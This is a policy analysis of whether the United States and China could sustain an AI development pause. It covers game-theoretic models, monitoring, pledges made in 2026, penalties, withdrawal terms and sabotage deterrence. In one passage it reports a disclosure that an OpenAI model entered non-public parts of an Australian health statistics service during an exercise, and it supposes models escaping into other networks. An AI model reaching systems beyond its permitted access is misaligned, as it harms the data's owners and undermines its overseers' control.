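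Greater danger gives states more to gain from an agreement, but it can also make the threat that enforces the agreement less believable. In Gan's simulation of AI development, a race carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe and a full 36-month pause carries 2.3 per cent. At those risks, the leader would rather stay paused than race in response if a rival broke the agreement. A rival willing to run the risk would know this, so no amount of monitoring could deter it. Safety research during the pause makes the leader's threat to race believable after 6.1 months, and cooperation can then last until month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28 per cent risk, the threat is believable from the start, but the countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement lasts about three days.

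Gan also assumes that a follower wins something decisive by overtaking a paused leader. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day gets ahead if the leader waits out the whole pause. But the leader then restarts and, in month 39.6, is still the first to reach the final milestone, AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The breakout is worth 3.2 only if the follower can use its temporary lead before then, perhaps in a military or cyber attack.

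Even when the countries could sustain an agreement, both racing is also an equilibrium, because a country that expects its rival to cheat does better by cheating too. Gan has therefore shown that an agreement could hold under these assumptions, but whether the countries would reach one depends on what each expects the other to do.

Gan's monitoring cost covers resources but not the secrets inspectors might learn, which Coe and Vaynman see as the main obstacle to arms control. At the start of the pause, each country is only 0.64 better off than in a race after subtracting the monitoring cost, and a year later it is only 0.30 better off. Either country would refuse inspections if they exposed secrets worth more to it than this gain.

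Governments also act on the risk they perceive, which may differ from the real risk and from what their rivals perceive. Roussel and colleagues argue that perceived risk is rising, citing expert letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023. But setting up an institute is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing, and so is a statement of concern by Trump or Xi. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported in September that the United States and China had both expressed concern while China was closing the gap. Their continued racing does not show whether they would accept a joint pause, because a government willing to pause with its rival will still race if it expects the rival to.

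### How a leading state could make its restraint believable

A trailing state may also fear what the leader would do after winning. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They focus on how a country uses an AI advantage, not whether it pauses development, and they aim to make a preventive attack on the United States less likely. But believable restraint would also reduce the winner's advantage. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, lowering *W* from 1 to 0.7 reduces the trailing state's threshold for joining a pause from 3.6 to 2.2.

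Spending money to show good faith would not reassure rivals. Suppose that dominance is worth 10 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one, and that a preventive war would leave either government with −5. If spending 2 on a gesture would prevent the war, the restrained government would end up with −2 instead of −5, and the aggressive one with 8 instead of −5. Both would make the gesture, so rivals could not use it to tell which kind of government they faced.

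A penalty greater than 10, the value of dominance, could deter a state from breaking the promise, but public promises are unlikely to carry one that large. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other states might be unable to punish a country that had become dominant. Even a sincere promise may not outlast the next election.

Patell and Guest suggest that a country put something valuable under another country's control. The United States, for example, could house many of its AI chips abroad and still use them remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. A dominant country might take the chips back by force, however, and chips that seem valuable today might be a trivial loss to a country that AI had made much richer. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to agree to such an arrangement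 now.

It could also try to make aggression impossible, for instance by building AI systems that refuse to help with it. Developers do not yet know how to make such refusals reliable. Rivals would also have to check that no unrestricted systems existed and that the restricted ones would not help to build one.

Smaller steps are available now. AI developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. Congress could require presidents to consult it before a first strike, and could narrow the exceptions that let them delay telling it about covert action. Each step is weak alone, but a rival that is unsure of American intentions may not need much reassurance. For example, if a rival considers subjugation five times as bad as war, it would attack only if it put the chance of subjugation above 20 per cent. If it sees a 60 per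 cent chance that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would abuse one, it puts the chance of subjugation at 30 per cent. The United States could prevent the attack by lowering the rival's estimate of the chance of abuse to 33 per cent, without having to prove its good intentions.

### What to measure

Analysts already measure the gap between the two countries, but in different ways. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag at up to nine months, while China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports a performance gap of about 3 per cent. Only a gap in months is much use for estimating response time. Gan's agreement could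 begin only if the lag were at least 7.3 months, assuming the follower learned nothing from the leader and had half its compute. Epoch AI's range extends well below and well above that figure.

Gan's result also depends on how much the follower learns from the leader. Models that anyone can download trail the best closed ones by about four months, according to Epoch AI, but this small gap could reflect copying or independent research. American efforts to stop distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) offer a partial test of which explanation is right. If copying matters as much as Gan assumes, Chinese developers that relied heavily on distillation should now slow down more than those that did not. Comparing Chinese developers with one another would help separate this effect from that of export controls, which affect them all.

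Compute may grow more slowly than Gan assumes, which would give an agreement more time. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that the dollar value of OpenAI's compute has grown about 2.2 times a year. To match Gan's assumption that compute doubles every six months, or quadruples every year, each dollar would also have to buy about 1.8 times as much computing power as the year before.

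If allies practised detection by hiding training projects from one another, finding 32 per cent of the projects within a year would meet Gan's threshold for the start of a pause. The exercises would also measure the cost of monitoring, which is currently assumed to be 27.

To distinguish a prisoner's dilemma from a trust dilemma, researchers would need to know whether each government would still advance if it were certain that its rival had stopped. They could ask serving officials this in confidential war games, and separately ask them to estimate the probability of a catastrophe if one country advanced alone. With Gan's other numbers, an estimate above 34 per cent would point to a trust dilemma. Officials may not answer honestly, so their choices after a simulated rival verifiably stops would be better evidence than their answers.

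## What states have promised on AI and what would follow a breach

No state has promised another that it will stop or cap its AI development. The promises governments had made by early December 2026 were about talking, reporting accidents, testing models and keeping people in charge. All of them are shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense.

| Pledge | Who made it | What it asks | Who could check | What a breach would cost |
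|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | United States, China | Talks on risks and benefits, a line for reporting incidents | Each government's own intelligence services | Nothing specified |
| Shenzhen understanding, 19 November 2026 | United States and, by the American account, China | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | Nobody at present | Nothing specified |
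| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Six countries, ten companies | Some outside testing, shared alerts | Outside testers, where companies let them in | Reputation |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | States that ratify it | Respect for human rights, democracy and the rule of law in the use of AI | National oversight bodies, a conference of the parties | Complaints and negotiation |

### The dialogue and the incident channel

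American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent then said they had agreed on an emergency line for AI incidents. TMTPost's *中方是否已同意建立中美人工智能安全对话机制？* (2026) reports that on 24 September a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman would not confirm this and suggested asking the responsible departments. By 26 September both governments had announced the agreement.

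*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the U.S. and Chinese announcements, which are almost identical. Each sets up a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese text calls it AI. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) says the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

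A government could break the promise to hold a dialogue only by failing to attend. The incident channel could require more, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of its most important terms: who would staff it, which incidents a government must report, and what should happen after an alert. For example, OpenAI has disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. It is unclear from public information whether the United States would have to warn China about an incident like that.

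Governments will sometimes have their own reasons to report an incident. Suppose that admitting one would do a government 1 unit of harm, through embarrassment and lost secrets, and that it would suffer 20 units if the other side mistook the incident for an attack. Reporting is then in its interest if the chance of such a mistake without a report is above 5 per cent. The chance would easily be that high if an American model got loose in Chinese networks. It would be lower if a model escaped only within its developer's own systems, because China would probably never hear of it.

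Chernobyl suggests that governments are slow to report an accident they expect to stay hidden. The Soviet Union announced the explosion of April 1986 only after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Within five months, governments had negotiated a convention that requires states to report nuclear accidents whose radiation could cross a border. The convention sets no penalty for failing to report, but these accidents are hard to hide because neighbouring states can detect the radiation. An AI accident may be easier to hide because it may leave nothing for other states to measure.

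A communication line also fails if one side doesn't answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two countries dealt with this problem separately at the September summit, where they agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to Wu (2026) in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*.

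Some of the most specific ideas for strengthening the channel have come from China. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, proposed that the two governments use the November round to define a serious risk, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and with what information. It also proposed that they decide what would follow if a government failed to report. The article does not suggest a penalty, but one would be the first in any AI arrangement between the two countries. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom EconoTimes cites, thinks the two sides could begin by exchanging non-sensitive technical information.

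Bessent set out a different agenda in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command" (reported in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). China's public summary mentioned neither topic. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a column for the Chinese magazine Caixin, Abiri (2026) also wanted the talks to turn to what developers must do before they release a system.

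On 24 November Caixin still described the November round as scheduled, but by 5 December neither government appears to have announced that it had taken place. Bessent had said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, so officials may count that meeting as the exchange. A missed date would be a minor breach, but also the first test of the arrangement.

### Human involvement in military decisions

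Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on a limit to military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of the limit from that interview. In the widest, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In another, AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". In the narrowest, nobody should launch a major military operation without a human being involved.

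The differences matter because armed forces already automate some decisions. For decades, warships have carried guns that can fire on incoming missiles without waiting for an order, since a sailor might react too slowly. The widest version would forbid such a gun if AI controlled it, while the narrower ones would allow it. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not mean a person must approve every shot.

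China's account contains no such agreement. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should work together against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The report presents this as Xi's own view and does not mention military decisions. The longer Chinese version, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on farm goods, energy and "super intelligence". It says the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for stable relations, but does not mention military AI either.

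The two accounts do not contradict each other. Xi may have agreed in conversation to something that his officials did not want to publish, or Bessent may have turned a general remark about human control into a specific promise. Either way, China could later deny the promise, and the United States would have no text to cite. Xi and President Joe Biden had made a narrower but much clearer promise in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

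Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Checking compliance would be extremely difficult because an inspector would need to see how orders move through a country's command systems, which are among its most closely guarded secrets. Even with a log showing that an officer approved a strike, the inspector could not tell whether the officer had thought about it or had two seconds to press a button. The other side might learn of a breach only during a war, when a diplomatic protest would have little effect.

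Both states may still keep the promise for nuclear weapons, because neither government wants a machine to start a nuclear war. Goldsmith and Posner would call this a coincidence of interest. It would break down first where waiting for a human could lose a battle, as in missile defence or combat between drone swarms. Military planners who expect the enemy to remove the human from such weapons have a reason to do so first.

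### Global rules, the Paris Call and the European convention

At the Shenzhen summit, Trump opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he accepted that AI had harmful elements needing careful management. Xi asked for coordination between the United States and China. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) adds that Xi had called for shared rules and technical standards at a July conference in Shanghai.

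Roussel and colleagues' model suggests the reverse, because in it the leading state is more willing to pause than the one behind. But Xi has not offered to pause. China gives up little by calling for coordination while Trump refuses global rules, and rules that slowed the leader could help the follower catch up. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, so he may value winning more than the model assumes. An offer by either government to let the other inspect one of its data centres would be much stronger evidence of its intentions than these speeches.

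On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Negotiators spent about 12 years on the Chemical Weapons Convention. A text that most governments could accept in one year would probably require little of them, but it might still be useful. The 1985 ozone convention contained almost no firm obligations, but the Montreal Protocol followed two years later.

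Smaller groups can move faster. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not.

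A company that breaks the Paris Call has less protection than a state would, because it is subject to courts and regulators. The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general models to report serious incidents, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. A developer that hid an incident could therefore be fined heavily under European law, whether or not the Paris Call existed. Koh describes this kind of domestic enforcement.

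The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* (2024) is the only treaty of the four. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the first signatories included the United States, Britain and the European Union, but not China. It takes effect once five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it.

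Each party to the convention must set up independent oversight at home and report to a conference of the parties. If two parties disagree about a breach, they negotiate or choose another peaceful method. A party can leave on about three months' notice. People whose rights a government violates may get help from their own courts, so the convention could have real effects in countries with strong courts. But it excludes national defence, so a secret military project to build frontier AI would not breach it. It also lets parties exempt activities that protect national security, and mostly does not apply to research on unreleased systems.

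### A treaty that allows members to stop a violator

None of these pledges sets a penalty, so the ideas about punishment come from proposals for stricter agreements. The simplest response to a breach is for the injured state to resume what it had stopped, as Gan assumes. It needs no one's permission, but both states are then back in the race the agreement was meant to prevent.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes much further. Its draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval for any run above 10²², and allow groups of more than 16 H100 chips to operate only in monitored buildings. It would also outlaw research that advances towards superintelligence. These restrictions would be severe, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the permitted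 computation and the halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would mean forgoing useful technology and giving up the American lead, and that governments do not yet have the will to adopt it.

Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would govern through an executive council, which could later admit others. Members would first use sanctions, visa bans and similar pressure against a violator, unless the danger was too urgent to wait. As a last resort, they could take "protective actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military attacks on AI hardware. Members would agree beforehand not to treat a proportionate protective action as aggression.

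Scher and colleagues think a coalition led by the United States and China could bring in nearly every other state or suppress its AI development. That is plausible, since few countries could withstand pressure from both. A breach by one of the two would be harder to handle. The council could hardly act when the accused held one of its first two seats, so the other great power would have to act largely alone. That power would also be relying on the violator to keep its promise not to retaliate after breaking the rest of the treaty.

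Whether a great power would attack depends on how it weighs the project against a war. Suppose that a successful attack would avert a loss of *L*, which could come either from AI that nobody controls or from subjugation by the country that built it. Let *r* be the probability of that loss if nobody attacks, *s* the chance that an attack stops the project, and *w* the chance that it starts a war costing *N*. The attack is worthwhile if

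*r* > *wN*/(*sL*)

The table shows how high *r* would have to be if the war were half as bad as the loss it was meant to prevent.

| Chance that the attack stops the project | 10% chance of war | 30% chance of war | 60% chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6% | 19% | 38% |
| 40% | 13% | 38% | 75% |
| 20% | 25% | 75% | Never worthwhile |

Many experts put the chance that future AI will cause human extinction at around 10 per cent, according to Scher and colleagues. A government that used this figure for *r* would attack only in the easiest case, where the target was exposed and unlikely to fight back, as perhaps a small country with one data centre would be. A nuclear power with many protected sites would fall near the bottom right of the table, where a government would have to be almost certain of disaster before attacking. A threat to attack such a power would be believable only if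 governments feared superintelligence far more than they do now.

Great powers have faced a similar choice before. In the early 1960s the Kennedy administration considered attacking China's nuclear weapons sites and sounded out the Soviet Union about acting together, as Burr and Richelson describe in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). The Soviets showed no interest, and China tested a bomb in October 1964. In 1969, during border fighting with China, the Soviet Union hinted that it might attack Chinese nuclear sites, but it did not. China was much weaker then than either the United States or China is now.

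### Leaving with four or twelve months' notice

A state that wants to escape its obligations may prefer to withdraw lawfully, so the effect of a penalty for breach also depends on how easy it is to leave. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal, during which the departing state must help the others establish that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves.

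Finke's shorter notice period of four months has a different purpose, which is to let members leave in time to compete with an outsider that is catching up. It would also give them some protection if one member left, since the others could give notice on the same day and all would be free at the same time. In Gan's example, a leader might need two months to restart its programme, which is less than the four-month notice period. But a 12-month period would be at least as long as Gan's follower needs to catch up at the start of a pause.

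The longer period has a drawback if the state leaving is a great power. The state would have to spend a year proving that it could not do what it was leaving to do. Some governments would stop complying instead, and the other members would again have to decide whether to attack. Finke warns that states are more likely to violate an agreement that preserves too little of their sovereignty, and a state would probably think this exit procedure preserves too little.

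An agreed end date could reduce the temptation to leave early. Finke looked at eight sets of arms control and environmental treaties and found that none sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They mainly deal with a member that wants to leave before then. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify, but developers who expected the limits to lapse could spend the last months preparing to race.

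Finke therefore recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out when AI development would be safe. Members could still withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. The organisation might base its decision on an expert council's judgement, but governments could disagree with the council about which risks matter most. Companies that would profit from an early end would also have reason to lobby it. A state that lost such an argument might feel cheated, even if every member had followed the rules.

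### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. If one state seems close to AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert interference, then openly launch cyberattacks on power and cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centres. Because each state knows that the others can do this, none makes a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and argue that it already describes the situation between the great powers.

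The proposal makes clear who would act, because the threatened state protects itself. Cyber sabotage is also a more credible threat than bombing, since it kills fewer people and the attacker can deny it. But deniability weakens the deterrent. Large training runs also fail for ordinary reasons, so a sabotaged government may blame bad luck or bad engineering and not learn that its rivals will stop it. If it does identify the attacker, it may feel it has to respond.

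The analogy with nuclear deterrence is also weaker than the name suggests. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, while a project approaches superintelligence gradually, and its rivals may disagree about how close it is. A state could therefore attack a project that was no threat, or wait until the AI has already helped its owner build better defences. Nuclear retaliation would destroy a society, whereas sabotage destroys equipment that a rich country can replace. The target can also protect its chips by spreading them over many sites or putting them underground, which would make them harder for inspectors to find.

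Attacks on nuclear programmes have had mixed results. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011) found in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack led Iraq to put far more effort into a secret weapons programme. After the wars of 2025 and 2026, inspectors knew less about Iran's enrichment than they had before the bombing. Attacks can delay a programme, but they may destroy the monitoring that a later agreement would depend on.

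To reduce the danger of escalation, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that governments make clear how they would respond at each stage, and that they build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. These measures should help, but they involve some of the same openness about AI projects that an agreement would require. Without that openness, a government that expected sabotage might attack first, or hurry to finish its own project before its rivals noticed.

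### Taking away chips and benefits

Other states could also deprive a violator of something it values. This is less likely to start a war than bombing a data centre, but it could still lead to one. When the United States cut off oil to Japan in 1941, Japan's leaders decided to fight before their reserves ran out.

The obvious threat against China, withholding chips, is losing force. Bessent told CNBC that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it was trying to develop its own, though he thought it was probably many years behind. If he is right, access to the more advanced chips that are still banned could be a valuable reward for joining an agreement, and losing that access would hurt. But the United States could hardly offer it without weakening the controls that keep China behind. China's best equivalent threat is to withhold rare earths.

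Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would give members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. A violator would presumably lose both. That loss could matter a great deal to a country without its own advanced AI, but not to the United States or China, which would supply most of the infrastructure. Hardware that blocks forbidden work would avoid this problem if the United States and China each held keys to the other's chips, but nobody has built such hardware yet.

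Even a moderate penalty could make an agreement cheaper to monitor. In Gan's example, inspectors need a 32 per cent chance of exposing a cheat in time when the only consequence is a return to racing. Suppose that a cheat caught in time also loses benefits worth 1.3 on the same scale. The chance of exposure then has to be only

0.7/(2.2 + 1.3) = 20 per cent

This would reduce each country's monitoring cost at the start of the pause from 0.86 to about 0.50. The penalty works only if inspectors expose a cheating country before it gains a decisive lead in AI, because after that it would no longer need the benefits.

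Each state would also have to believe that the other would impose the penalty, even if the state imposing it lost trade or supplies as a result. One way around this problem is to adapt Patell and Guest's idea of keeping assets abroad, with a third country holding the assets and handing them over after a proven breach. The host would need to be strong enough to resist pressure from either side, and someone would have to decide what counted as proof. In the nearest recent precedent, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022, but Russia continued its war in Ukraine. The freeze also gave other governments more reason to keep valuable assets at home.
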